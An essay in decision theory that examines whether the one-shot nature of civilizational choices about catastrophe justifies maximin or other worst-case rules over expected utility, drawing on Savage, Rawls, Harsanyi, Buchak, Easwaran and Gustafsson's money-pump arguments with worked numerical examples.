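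Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy. It compares a decision to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. The analogy is likely to be weaker for a civilization that has no agreed odds than for a man with 26 cards in front of him. That is a reason to be less confident in the analysis, but unclear odds alone don't make maximin more plausible.

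### How much caution the axioms allow

The axioms leave open how bad a catastrophe is compared with anything else. Suppose again that 100 stands for a future that goes well, 0 for catastrophe and 50 for a safe but diminished future. The utility of the sure 50 determines how large a risk of catastrophe a person will accept for the chance of 100:

| Utility of the sure 50 | Risk of catastrophe at which the person is indifferent |
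|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.995 | 0.5% |
| 0.999999 | 1 in a million |

The top row matches expected value. Someone with the preferences in the bottom row would give up half of everything to avoid a risk of one in 500,000. Every row is consistent with the axioms, which rule out only someone who would refuse the gamble no matter how small the risk.

So maximizing expected utility does not require maximizing expected value, as Zhao points out. In his example, a contestant playing for charity on a game show has already won $50,000. The contestant can leave with that or try a $1 million question, with a 10% chance of answering correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. Every dollar does the same amount of good, so trying the question has twice the expected value, $100,000 against $50,000. Zhao still thinks it seems permissible to leave. Someone who maximizes expected utility can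 also leave if, for example, utility is the square root of the money raised. Leaving then has a utility of about 224, and trying the question has an expected utility of 100.

Savage gives only limited support for ranking gambles by expected value. Besides the long-run argument, he mentions one from Daniel Bernoulli that applies even to a single gamble. If a gamble can change a person's wealth only slightly, and utility changes smoothly with wealth, then utility is almost linear over that range, so expected utility and expected value rank gambles in nearly the same way. This argument requires small stakes, so it doesn't support using expected value when a civilization's whole future depends on the result.

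Savage also argues that even the worst outcome should have a limited disutility, since every day people accept a slight risk to everything they have to avoid more moderate losses. Utility functions that fall without limit, like the one in Whelan's model, may describe moderate amounts of wealth well but can't, in his view, be "taken seriously over extreme ranges". A defender of lexical priority for extinction would answer that extinction differs from losing one's own wealth. Savage's point about daily behaviour doesn't answer that objection by itself, but the defender must still explain why extinction alone should be exempt.

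### Each person's chance of survival

Some arguments do support expected value itself in a single large choice. One is based on each affected person's chances. In Zhao's avalanche case, a rescuer can save four of ten hikers for certain or take an even chance of saving all or none. If the rescuer picks the four at random, the safe option gives each hiker a 40% chance of survival, while the gamble gives each a 50% chance. Every hiker who wants to live therefore has a reason to prefer the gamble, even though it will happen only once.

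An essay on the website Reducing Suffering proves the general result. Suppose N people are in danger and an option will save some number of them, T, chosen at random. If T turns out to be t, each person's chance of being among them is t/N. Weighting these chances by the probability of each t gives:

each person's chance of being saved = expected value of T ÷ N

So the option that saves the most people in expectation also gives each person the best chance of being saved. The hikers' attitudes to risk make no difference, because each of them faces a choice like Peirce's. Both options have the same two possible outcomes, and one option makes the good outcome more likely.

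The argument needs another premise to get from the hikers' preferences to what the rescuer should do. That premise is the *ex ante Pareto principle*, which, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decisions, favours an option if it is "better for each person separately, taking uncertainty into account". The economist John Harsanyi combined this principle with expected utility theory and impartiality to derive a form of utilitarianism. Under these assumptions, a rescuer shouldn't be averse to risk about the number of lives saved, because that would give every hiker a worse chance. This directly challenges the rescuer with square-root utility, who saves the four.

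The argument also avoids a problem that correlated risks cause for the long-run argument. Suppose one project will help 100 people if a scientific theory is true, which has a probability of 5%, and a second will help 2 people if the theory is false. Repetition won't average this risk out, but each of N people still has a 5/N chance of being helped by the first project and only a 1.9/N chance of being helped by the second.

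However, the hikers' agreement depends on random selection. If the rescuer can safely reach only four particular hikers, those four will prefer the safe option and the other six will prefer the gamble. The argument also assumes that everyone stands to gain the same thing. If some would avoid malaria and others only a cold, as the Reducing Suffering essay notes, each person's chance of getting help is not enough to compare the options. We also need to know how good each benefit is, and why a person should maximize their own expected utility. The four axioms offer an answer to the last question, but they allow people to be averse to risk about how well their own lives go.

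#### Everyone dying together

A more serious objection is that individual chances of dying leave out how many people could die together. Suppose one option carries a 1% chance that all eight billion people die, and another is certain to kill a randomly chosen 1% of them. Under both options, each person has a 1% chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is 80 million. Many people would still think it much worse to risk killing everyone. Economists call this attitude *catastrophe aversion*. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) compare methods of valuing reductions in the risk of death, and catastrophe aversion is one of several properties they look for, along with a preference for sharing risks equally.

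Concern about how outcomes are distributed can favour either option. In the hikers' case, someone who dislikes unequal outcomes might prefer the gamble because all ten share the same fate, while someone averse to catastrophe might prefer that at least a few survive. *Assessing risky social situations* explores how to respect individual interests without being indifferent to how outcomes are distributed. One could also reject the ex ante Pareto principle. A screening programme for a rare cancer might leave each person slightly worse off in expectation, yet a health service might adopt it for the sake of the few who would otherwise end up worst off.

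A defender of expected value can accept much of this objection by counting more than lives. If eight billion deaths at once would also destroy everything people have built and prevent any recovery, the outcome is more than a hundred times as bad as 80 million deaths, and the expected value calculation should use that larger figure. The objection succeeds against adding up individual chances of survival, but it doesn't show that the extra badness is infinite or that the probability of the outcome is irrelevant.

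#### People who are not yet born

The argument is harder to apply to future people. The Reducing Suffering essay describes a case in which two million people will come into existence tomorrow and be tortured for an hour. One button has a one-in-a-million chance of sparing them all, and another will certainly spare exactly one. The first gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of being spared and the second a one-in-two-million chance, so they would all vote for the first if anyone could ask them. This imagined vote makes sense because the same two million people will exist whichever button is pressed.

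Extinction changes who will exist. Suppose a cautious policy leads to ten billion future people, while a risky one has an even chance of leading to thirty billion different people or to none. The risky policy produces more people in expectation, 15 billion against 10 billion, but it doesn't raise anyone's chance of survival, because no one in either group could exist under both policies. Since the population isn't fixed, we can't divide the expected number of survivors by N to get each person's chance. Harsanyi's result also assumes a fixed population. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes later extensions to changing populations that reach different conclusions, some utilitarian and some not.

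If most of the value at stake in a civilizational choice lies in people who may never exist, the individual-chances argument supports expected value only for the rest. The Reducing Suffering essay ultimately accepts expected value for isolated choices as a basic intuition, a position close to Putnam's.

### Checking which theory an argument attacks

The third step of the argument from a single choice concludes that expected value has no authority. Even if that is right, expected utility may still have authority. We can test whether a case for a worst-case rule is an objection to expected utility or only to expected value by assigning catastrophe a very large but finite disutility. If that resolves the objection, it was only to expected value; if not, its defender has to reject at least one of the four axioms and explain why.

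An argument fails this check when it begins with reasonable caution, such as the contestant's decision to keep $50,000, and ends with a rule that requires sacrificing almost anything to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Expected utility already allows for the contestant's caution, so the example does not support the rule.

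## What else is needed to get from an unrepeatable choice to a worst-case rule

The argument from a single choice concludes that we should choose based on the worst possible outcome. Its earlier steps can at most remove a reason for using expected value. They don't favour maximin over acting on the most likely outcome, or over an average that gives bad outcomes extra weight. A worst-case rule therefore needs a further premise, and the best-known candidate comes from political philosophy.

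### Rawls's conditions for maximin

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. In this imagined *original position*, people don't know their class, talents, generation or even how averse they are to risk. Rawls argues that they would choose as if an enemy were going to assign their places, first securing equal basic liberties and then making the prospects of the worst-off as good as possible.

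This looks like maximin, but Rawls says that maximin is not in general a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty. He borrows from the economist William Fellner three conditions that make the rule more plausible:

- *Unknown odds*: the chooser cannot know how likely the circumstances are, or has only very insecure estimates.
- *A satisfactory minimum*: the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
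- *Intolerable alternatives*: the rejected options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

Each condition meets an objection to the rule. If nobody knows the odds, ignoring them wastes little information. If the guaranteed minimum is good enough, the chooser loses little by ignoring further gains. If the other options could have intolerable outcomes, the chooser has a serious reason to avoid them. Rawls thinks the case for maximin is clearest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree.

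The three conditions don't include being one-shot, and a one-shot choice need not meet any of them. Whether to buy a one-dollar raffle ticket with printed odds, offered only once, is an unrepeatable choice that meets none of the conditions. A hiker with plenty of food who finds unfamiliar mushrooms every day repeatedly faces the choice of whether to eat them, and all three conditions hold each time.

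### What finality does in Rawls's argument

Rawls says that the people in the original position choose once and for all, and that "there is no second chance", but he uses this finality to make a different argument from the one based on a single choice.

Rawls holds that the agreement made in the original position is valid only if the parties can honour it in all foreseeable circumstances. A principle that maximized average utility might require some of them to accept a lifelong loss of freedom so that others could have more. They might be unable to keep such an agreement, and they could not renegotiate it because it is permanent, so they could not make it in good faith. Rawls calls this consideration the *strains of commitment*. He contrasts the agreement with an ordinary gamble, where someone can take a chance while intending to recover if things go badly.

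The worst outcome therefore matters because somebody has to live with it willingly. This reasoning applies poorly to extinction, because nobody would be left to keep or break the agreement. It applies better to a future in which people survive under conditions they would never accept.

Rawls also rejects a version of the long-run argument. The economist Francis Edgeworth had proposed that self-interested people would accept the principle of utility because, over many occasions, following it would probably give each of them the most. Rawls replies that this argument requires decisions with small, similar and largely independent effects, and people whose gains and losses even out over their lives. His counterexample is a country that abolishes its tariffs on imported food, which may permanently change the relative positions of its landed and industrial classes.

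These are close to the limits of the long-run argument that Schwarz and Zhao acknowledge. But Rawls, the most famous defender of maximin reasoning, doesn't go straight from them to maximin. He concludes that Edgeworth's reasoning could at best support the principle of utility for lesser questions of policy, and he supports his own principles with separate arguments, including the three conditions.

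### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects to maximin with an example. Someone in New York has two job offers: a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that starts the next day, so taking it means flying there. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, which is worse than being stuck with the New York job. Maximin therefore requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never drive over a bridge or get married. He attributes the problem to maximin's violation of Continuity.

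A Rawlsian can reply that the example meets only the condition of intolerable alternatives. Safety records give good evidence about the odds of a crash, and the traveller cares a great deal about getting the better job. Rawls can therefore recommend the flight too.

Rawls replied to Harsanyi in a 1974 paper that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for small-scale cases such as a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that his counterexamples have nothing to do with scale, since a health service allocating treatment to hundreds of thousands of people faces the same question as a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic. He also asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply to it. Anyone who defends maximin for civilizational choices has to answer that question too, so the size of the choice can't justify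 the rule by itself. The three conditions are a more convincing defense than Rawls's reply because none of them depends on size.

Harsanyi also makes a claim that is harder to answer, that maximin gives reasonable advice only when expected utility gives much the same advice. We can test this by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0, the best outcome 1 and the guaranteed minimum 0.99, since the chooser is supposed to care little about anything above it. Someone who maximizes expected utility then takes the guaranteed minimum whenever the risk of the worst outcome is above 1%. If the risk is unknown but could easily be higher than that, they have good reason to play safe without adopting maximin.

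The two rules disagree only if the risk is clearly below 1%. In that case, maximin is right only if the remaining 0.01 of utility counts for nothing. This is a much stronger condition than Rawls's, which requires only that the chooser care very little about it.

Rawls discusses a similar difficulty. Suppose one option pays either 0 or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always favours the second option, because 1/n is more than 0. If n is 1,000, that means giving up a possible 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001. Rawls agrees that choosing by maximin becomes irrational once n is large enough. His defence is that social institutions don't offer such choices, because the worst-off can't gain or lose a trivial amount while everything else changes enormously. That may be true of a just society's institutions, but it doesn't support a rule for catastrophic risks, where a tiny reduction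 in risk might require giving up a great deal.

Rawls also grants that people who understood the hazards of the original position might be so risk-averse that maximizing average utility would lead to nearly the same choices as his own principle. In that case, he prefers his principle partly because it is simpler, which is a much more modest claim than that it has lexical priority over everything else.

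### Precaution against catastrophe

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner extended Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in 2006. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, he wanted a defensible version of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that society should act against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty. He proposed using maximin when Rawls's three conditions hold and the outcomes considered are "realistic". Gardiner thinks this matches common judgments about insurance and climate change. If he is right, people who disagree about climate policy are disagreeing about whether the conditions hold.

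*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures these intuitions, and argues that a varied set of precautionary practices from navigation captures them better. However, Hopster observes that all scholars working on the precautionary principle seem to accept the requirement that threats be realistic.

But this requirement makes it harder to say that the odds are unknown. Without it, the chooser would have to consider every disaster anyone could imagine, but applying it means judging which disasters are likely enough to count, as Buchak (2019) points out in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. One could reply that a threat can be plausible, in the sense of having scientific arguments behind it, even if no one can put a number on its probability. Still, someone who can dismiss an alien invasion while taking runaway warming seriously is not completely ignorant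 of the odds.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle but accepts a limited version of it. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he argues that the principle reflects a common tendency to notice how bad a harm would be and neglect how improbable it is. His limited version, the "anti-catastrophe principle", applies when the worst case is catastrophic and regulators cannot assign it a probability. He thinks they should then take special precautions, while still considering their cost.

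Sunstein has also objected that Gardiner's version risks being trivial, because people who care very little about what they would give up should obviously give it up to avoid a catastrophe. Buchak turns this into a dilemma. If maximin applies only when the non-disastrous outcomes are about equally good, it doesn't apply to most policies, including most climate policies. If it applies even when those outcomes differ a lot, it requires us to ignore differences that matter.

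### Rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes

Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, avoids this dilemma because it is sensitive to every outcome. It starts with the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. For a gamble with two outcomes, this means:

value = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

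p is the probability of the best outcome, and the function r describes the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and utilities are the same as values, a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 0 is worth 0 + (0.99² × 100) = 98.01. This chooser will give up at most 1.99 to escape the risk, while someone who goes by expected value will give up at most 1.

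Buchak argues that choosing well involves both making sure that things don't go too badly and keeping a chance that they go very well. She thinks there are many reasonable ways to balance these goals. She tentatively holds that giving the worse half of the possibilities about five times as much weight as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. The function r(p) = p^2.5 comes near that ratio, and someone who used it would give up at most 2.48 to escape the gamble. She considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well.

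Her theory also explains why the appeal to a single choice is partly right. Someone with r(p) = p² refuses one of Samuelson's bets but accepts a package of three or more. Attitudes to risk matter more when a choice comes only once, and a cautious person can reasonably choose differently than they would if it were repeated.

Buchak adds a moral reason for caution. When we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, she thinks we should take only risks that no reasonable person would reject as too great. For example, a driver whose rear seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing them, but doesn't need permission to repair them and make the passengers late. Future people can't give permission for the risks we take with their climate, so we should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Buchak admits that she can't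 explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. If she is right, a civilization should be more cautious than most individuals are, but not so cautious that it follows maximin.

#### From heavy weights to infinite ones

This theory comes close to a worst-case rule only if the chooser is enormously risk-averse. To give up half of the 100 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of getting 0, a chooser would need r(p) to be about p^693,000, whereas Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution at a power of about 2.6. Even at a power of 693,000, the chooser would give up almost nothing if the risk were one in a trillion.

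Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes two ways to get a full worst-case rule from Buchak's theory. One is to set r to 0 for every chance short of certainty. This produces maximin, but it abandons Buchak's requirement that improving any possible outcome must make a gamble better. The other is to allow infinite weights, so that the worst outcome can take priority over all the others while improvements elsewhere still count. A worst-case rule can therefore be a coherent extension of Buchak's theory in this respect, but it requires a reason to give an outcome infinite weight however improbable it is, and the fact that a choice is made only once does not provide that reason.

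#### When the probabilities are uncertain

*Maxmin expected utility*, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, is a rule for choosing when probabilities are uncertain. The chooser has a range of probabilities that seem reasonable for each outcome, rather than a single probability. They work out each option's expected utility under every probability in the range and take the option whose lowest result is highest.

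Suppose the 1% in our gamble is only an estimate, and the true chance of getting 0 could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. If we again treat utilities as equal to values, the gamble is worth between 95 and 99.8. This chooser uses the lowest value, 95, and so would give up at most 5 to avoid the risk. If the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the lowest value is 0 and the rule agrees with maximin. This is the most extreme form of Rawls's condition of unknown odds, and it would require someone to take seriously the possibility that disaster is certain and to learn nothing from any evidence against it.

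The table shows the most each rule would give up, out of 100, to remove a risk of ending with 0. The figures for maxmin expected utility assume the true risk could be up to five times the estimate.

| Rule | Estimated risk of 1% | Estimated risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 1.99 | 0.0002 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 5 | 0.0005 |
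| Maximin | Anything short of 100 | Anything short of 100 |

#### Keeping options open

A planner can also have reason to be cautious without being averse to risk. In a 1974 paper, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development could not be undone and later information might show that it was a mistake. They found that even a planner who goes by expected value should count the loss of future options against development. Economists call the benefit of keeping options open *option value*.

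Suppose the chooser in the recurring gamble could take a sure 50 instead. Committing to the gamble now has an expected value of 99. If the chooser could wait and learn whether the gamble will end at 0, they would take the 50 after bad news and the gamble after good news, for an expected value of (0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × 50) = 99.5. Waiting is therefore worth up to 0.5. If the risk of ending at 0 were 20%, waiting would raise the expected value from 80 to 90 and be worth up to 10.

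Option value depends on being able to learn something and choose again. If no information will arrive, or if the sure 50 disappears in the meantime, waiting is worth nothing. So the argument applies to an irreversible step that can be postponed, not to a one-shot choice that someone must make now.

A one-shot choice thus permits some risk aversion that would be pointless over a long series of similar choices, but it does not support lexical priority. Under all the moderate rules in the table, the amount worth giving up for safety shrinks as the risk shrinks. To justify a large sacrifice however small the risk, a defender has to make a further claim that could equally be made about a choice that recurs every day: that the odds are completely unknown, that gains above the minimum are worthless, or that the worst outcome deserves infinite weight.

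### When every option could end in disaster

Rawls's conditions assume that one option guarantees an acceptable minimum. Harsanyi's example similarly stipulates that the person who stays in New York has no chance of dying in the near future. In reality that person could die too, so the worst outcome of both jobs is death, and maximin ranks them equally. Rawls accepts that the strains of commitment would likewise become irrelevant to his argument if all the available principles carried similar risks.

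A simple climate model of Buchak's shows how much this matters. An "industrious" policy gives future people a 5% chance of drastic warming, with a utility of −10,000, and a 95% chance of 500. A "precautionary" policy reduces the chance of drastic warming to 1%, but future people otherwise get 0. The numbers are only illustrative. Since both policies could end in the same disaster, the worst-case rules disagree with one another:

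| Rule | Policy chosen | Benefit above which the industrious policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Industrious | About 420 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p^2.5 | Precautionary | About 1,090 |
| Maximin | Neither (a tie) | None, since the tie remains |
| Possibility leximin | Industrious | 0 |
| Stochastic leximin | Precautionary | None, however large the benefit |

Possibility leximin chooses the policy that makes disaster five times as likely, because it ignores that difference and then compares 500 with 0. Only stochastic leximin gives absolute priority to reducing the chance of disaster, but it uses probabilities that are unavailable under Rawls's first condition, so its defenders can't also appeal to unknown odds. Buchak's rule also recommends precaution, but it wouldn't if the benefits of industry were about twice as large.

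Readers can therefore check a worst-case argument by asking which of the three conditions the choice meets and what the worst outcome of the recommended option is. If that outcome is also intolerable, the condition of intolerable alternatives no longer gives a reason to prefer one option to the other, and defending the recommendation requires comparing how likely the disasters are. An argument fails this check if its proponent considers the disasters that could follow from one option but assumes the other is safe, or can show only that the choice happens once.

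## Which worst-case rules can be money-pumped

Some of the worst-case rules that disagree about Buchak's climate model let an exploiter money-pump the people who follow them, which means getting them to pay for something they could have kept for free. Whether a rule allows this depends on how it uses probabilities.

### Five rules and four lotteries

The rules at issue all give some priority to the worst outcome:

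- *Maximin* compares only the worst possible outcomes.
- *Possibility leximin* lists each option's distinct possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the lists from the bottom up, ignoring probabilities. If one list runs out before a difference appears, the longer list wins, because its remaining outcomes are all better.
- *Stochastic leximin* finds the lowest outcome that is more likely under one option than under the other, and favours the option that makes it less likely.
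- The *two-tier rule* minimizes the probability of catastrophe and uses expected value only to break exact ties.
- *Easwaran's rule* compares worst outcomes and, if they tie, compares a risk-weighted average of everything else.

Possibility leximin adapts an idea meant for people who have no probabilities. In *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin identifies a set of properties that only lexicographic maximin satisfies when the chooser is completely ignorant. Gustafsson found that leximin depends on how finely states are divided. Possibility leximin avoids this by comparing lists of distinct outcomes.

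Easwaran's rule keeps Buchak's formula but lets the weights become infinite. If p is the chance of getting at least a given outcome, one of the weighting functions that Easwaran considers is:

weight = −ln(1 − p)

The weight is about 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Everyone is certain to get at least the worst outcome, so a difference between two worst outcomes has infinite weight and outranks everything else.

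We can compare the rules on four lotteries, in which 0 stands for catastrophe:

| Lottery | Possible outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 for certain | 1 |
| Steady | 1% chance of 0, 99% chance of 50 | 49.5 |
| Mixed | 1% chance of 0, 29% chance of 40, 70% chance of 100 | 81.6 |
| Bold | 5% chance of 0, 95% chance of 100 | 95 |

No two rules give the same ranking:

| Rule | Ranking, best first |
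|---|---|
| Maximin | Safe, then the other three tied |
| Possibility leximin | Safe, Bold, Steady, Mixed |
| Stochastic leximin | Safe, Steady, Mixed, Bold |
| Two-tier rule | Safe, Mixed, Steady, Bold |
| Easwaran's rule | Safe, Bold, Mixed, Steady |

Every rule ranks Safe first, although its expected value is only 1. Possibility leximin ranks Bold second because its second-worst outcome is 100. Bold's fivefold risk of catastrophe doesn't affect that ranking, but it puts Bold last under stochastic leximin and the two-tier rule. These two rules rank Steady and Mixed differently, although both options carry a 1% risk. Stochastic leximin ranks Steady higher because it has no chance of ending at 40, while the two-tier rule ranks Mixed higher because it has a higher expected value.

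Under Easwaran's rule, Bold scores about 300, Mixed 256 and Steady 230, so Bold's better prize makes up for its greater risk of catastrophe. But this order depends on the weighting function. Another of Easwaran's functions, tan(πp/2), rises faster as p approaches 1. With that function, Steady scores about 3,183, Mixed 2,664 and Bold 1,271, the same order as under stochastic leximin. A commitment to put the worst outcome first therefore does little to determine the choice between options that could all end in catastrophe.

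The definitions of stochastic leximin in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* and in Easwaran's paper (which calls the rule "leximin") contain the same slip. Read literally, they favour the option with the *greater* probability of the lowest outcome on which the options differ. Bold would then beat Steady because it is more likely to end in catastrophe. Easwaran also describes the rule as "a single-minded focus on avoiding bad outcomes", so the definitions should clearly favour the smaller probability.

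### A pump against violations of Independence

Independence, the axiom about mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, rests on the idea that improving one part of a gamble should improve the whole gamble. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, an earlier paper by Gustafsson, illustrates this with a coin toss that decides between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. If someone adds spending money to the Freedonia trip and changes nothing else, the whole prospect gets better.

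Preferences like those in Allais's example don't fit this. In a simpler version, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss between $3 million and nothing, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Call the sure million A, the coin toss B and getting nothing C. A two-in-three chance of B, and otherwise C, is a one-in-three chance of $3 million. The same mix of A and C is a two-in-three chance of $1 million. So this person prefers A to B, but prefers the mix of B and C to the mix of A and C.

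Gustafsson's pump turns that reversal into a payment. The person starts with the mixture of B and C, and events can then unfold as follows:

1. At the first choice, an exploiter offers to exchange the mixture for a copy that pays slightly less in every outcome, say $10 less.
2. A random draw with a two-in-three chance of success then takes place. If the person accepted the exchange, the draw gives them B or C, minus $10, and there is nothing more to decide. If they declined and the draw fails, they get C.
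3. If they declined and the draw succeeds, they hold B and face a second choice, because the exploiter now offers them A in return for it.

The person knows all this in advance and uses sophisticated choice, also called *backward induction*. At the second choice they would take A, since they prefer it to B. Declining the first offer would therefore leave them with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Accepting it gives them a one-in-three chance of $3 million for a $10 fee, which they prefer if the fee is small enough, so they accept. Declining both offers would have given them the same chance of $3 million without paying the fee.

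This person pays the fee because they have foresight. Someone who considered each offer in isolation would refuse to pay $10 for a worse copy of what they had, and would later swap B for A. They would end up with a gamble they had ranked lower, but the exploiter would get no fee. Gustafsson still assumes foresight, because being exploited by someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that you are irrational.

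Backward induction is often controversial because it can require people to trust their future rationality even after they have made an irrational choice. This pump avoids that problem because accepting the first offer leaves no further choices. The person only has to trust that, if declining were rational, they would choose rationally afterward.

The argument also assumes that the rational option at the second choice depends only on what can still happen, which a resolute chooser would deny. It further assumes that someone who prefers one gamble to another would still prefer it if they were certain to pay some small fee for it. This last assumption is harmless for most people, but it fails for some followers of worst-case rules.

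### Pumping possibility leximin

Someone who follows possibility leximin has preferences that reverse in the same way. Let A now be 5 for certain, B a coin toss between 4 and 10, and C 4 for certain. Possibility leximin favours A over B because 5 is better than B's worst outcome, 4. A second coin toss can mix each of them with C:

| Gamble | Chance of 4 | Chance of 5 | Chance of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
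| B or C | 75% | None | 25% |
| A or C | 50% | 50% | None |

Both mixtures have a worst outcome of 4, so possibility leximin compares their next-worst outcomes, which are 10 for the mixture of B and C and 5 for the mixture of A and C. It therefore ranks the mixture of B and C higher, and so violates Independence.

Suppose the chooser holds the mixture of B and C. The exploiter offers to swap it for a copy with a 9 in place of the 10. The chooser foresees that if they decline and the toss gives them B, they will accept a later offer to swap B for A. Declining the first offer therefore leaves them with either 4 or 5. Accepting it leaves them with either 4 or 9, which ranks higher, so they accept. They would have had either 4 or 10 if they had declined both offers.

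The exploiter could ask for much more than 1. Any copy whose better outcome is above 5 still ranks higher than the mixture of A and C, so the chooser would accept a cut from 10 to 5.01. If the 10 were a million, they would still accept a cut to 5.01, even if B were almost certain to give the million, because possibility leximin ignores probabilities.

#### Why the fee falls only on the good outcome

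In Gustafsson's pump, the person choosing between millions pays $10 whatever happens, whereas the follower of possibility leximin pays only if the outcome would have been 10. The exploiter can't charge this follower a fee in every outcome. With a fee of 0.01, for example, the copy would give either 3.99 or 9.99. Its worst outcome would be lower than the 4 guaranteed by the mixture of A and C, so the follower would decline the exchange, as they would with any fee, however small.

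Gustafsson's premise that some small certain cost is always acceptable is therefore false for this chooser. They prefer the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C, but would not if every outcome in the first mixture were even slightly worse. Gustafsson also offers a weaker premise, on which the exploiter collects the fee only with some probability. That doesn't help either. Any chance of paying the fee when the outcome is 4 still lowers the worst case, so the exploiter must collect it only when the outcome is 10.

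A defender of possibility leximin could object that this is not a sure loss, since the chooser pays only a quarter of the time and otherwise ends up where they would have been. But the exploiter risks nothing, and the chooser's own rule ranks an option that yields 4 or 10 above one that yields 4 or 9. To call the result irrational, we need a principle slightly stronger than Gustafsson's: a rational person doesn't end up with something that is never better, and sometimes worse, than what they could have kept for free. It is hard to see why someone who cares about the difference between 9 and 10 would reject this principle.

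Refusing a certain fee doesn't solve the chooser's problem. They still swap B for A if they get the chance, and so end up with 4 or 5, although they ranked 4 or 10 higher and could have had it. They haven't paid anyone, but their later choice has defeated the plan that their rule ranked best at the start.

When the worst outcome is extinction, the exploiter loses little by charging only in the good outcome. Owing a fee can't make an extinct civilization worse off, so even a nominally certain fee matters only if people survive. The worked example therefore fits extinction better than one in which the fee makes the worst outcome even worse.

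#### The same pump works on Easwaran's rule

Using probabilities does not by itself prevent this. Easwaran's rule favours A over B because A's worst outcome is higher. Mixing each with C gives two options with the same worst outcome, so the rule ranks them by their risk-weighted averages. With the logarithmic function, the mixture of B and C scores −ln(0.75) × 6, or about 1.73, and the mixture of A and C scores −ln(0.5) × 1, or about 0.69. The rule therefore favours the mixture with B, the same reversal as under possibility leximin.

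If the exploiter cuts the 10 to 9, the copy scores about 1.44, still more than 0.69, so the chooser accepts. The chooser would keep accepting cuts until the 10 had fallen to about 6.4. This chooser is somewhat harder to exploit than a follower of possibility leximin, because the size and the probability of the better outcome both matter, but an exploiter can still profit without risk. The tangent function gives the same result, also with a limit of about 6.4.

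The problem arises because the rule compares gambles by their worst outcomes first, and mixing two gambles with a third can change those outcomes. Without C, the rule ranks A above B because A's worst outcome is better, whatever else they offer. Once each is mixed with C, which can give 4, A loses that advantage and the chance of 10 determines the ranking.

### Maximin's indifference to everything else

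Maximin has a different fault. Like the other rules, it ranks A above B, but it ranks the mixture of A and C equal to the mixture of B and C because the worst outcome of both is 4. In general, mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble can remove the difference between their worst outcomes but never reverse it, so a maximin preference can become a tie but not the opposite preference.

Gustafsson defends several versions of Independence separately. The weakest forbids only reversals, so maximin satisfies it and the pump described above does not apply. A stronger version, which expected utility theory needs, also forbids ties of this kind. To extend the pump to ties, Gustafsson assumes that worsening one possible outcome of a gamble makes the whole gamble worse.

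If that assumption held, it would turn a tie into a reversal. Maximin still favours a slightly worse copy of A, which pays 4.5 for certain, over B, whose worst outcome is 4. The assumption implies that mixing the copy with C is worse than mixing A with C, and therefore worse than mixing B with C. This reversal would make the pump work again. Under maximin, however, all of these mixtures are equally good because each could end at 4, so the assumption fails and no preference reverses.

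This hardly counts in maximin's favor. A maximin chooser who holds the mixture of B and C does not mind whether its better outcome is 10, 9 or 4.01, so an exploiter can simply ask for the difference instead of making a series of offers, and maximin gives the chooser no reason to refuse. The same flaw made maximin rank the bus and the car equally, and Gustafsson and Easwaran both classify it as a failure of dominance.

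Maximin's defenders could reply that this indifference is just extreme caution. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) treats infinitely risk-averse preferences as a legitimate limit of very risk-averse ones. But at every finite level of risk aversion, people still prefer a chance of 10 to the same chance of 9. The indifference appears only at the limit, so even extreme caution is not a reason to reject improvements that have no downside.

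### Why stochastic leximin escapes

Stochastic leximin is free of both faults because it compares probabilities, and mixing affects those in a regular way. If a chooser mixes X and Y in the proportion p with the same third gamble Z, then for every possible outcome:

chance in the mixture with X − chance in the mixture with Y = p × (chance in X − chance in Y)

Z contributes the same amount to both mixtures, so it cancels out. Mixing shrinks every difference in probability between X and Y by the same factor, p, without eliminating or reversing any of them. The lowest outcome on which the options differ therefore stays the same, and so does the option that makes it less likely. Stochastic leximin depends only on these two facts, so its ranking doesn't change and Independence holds.

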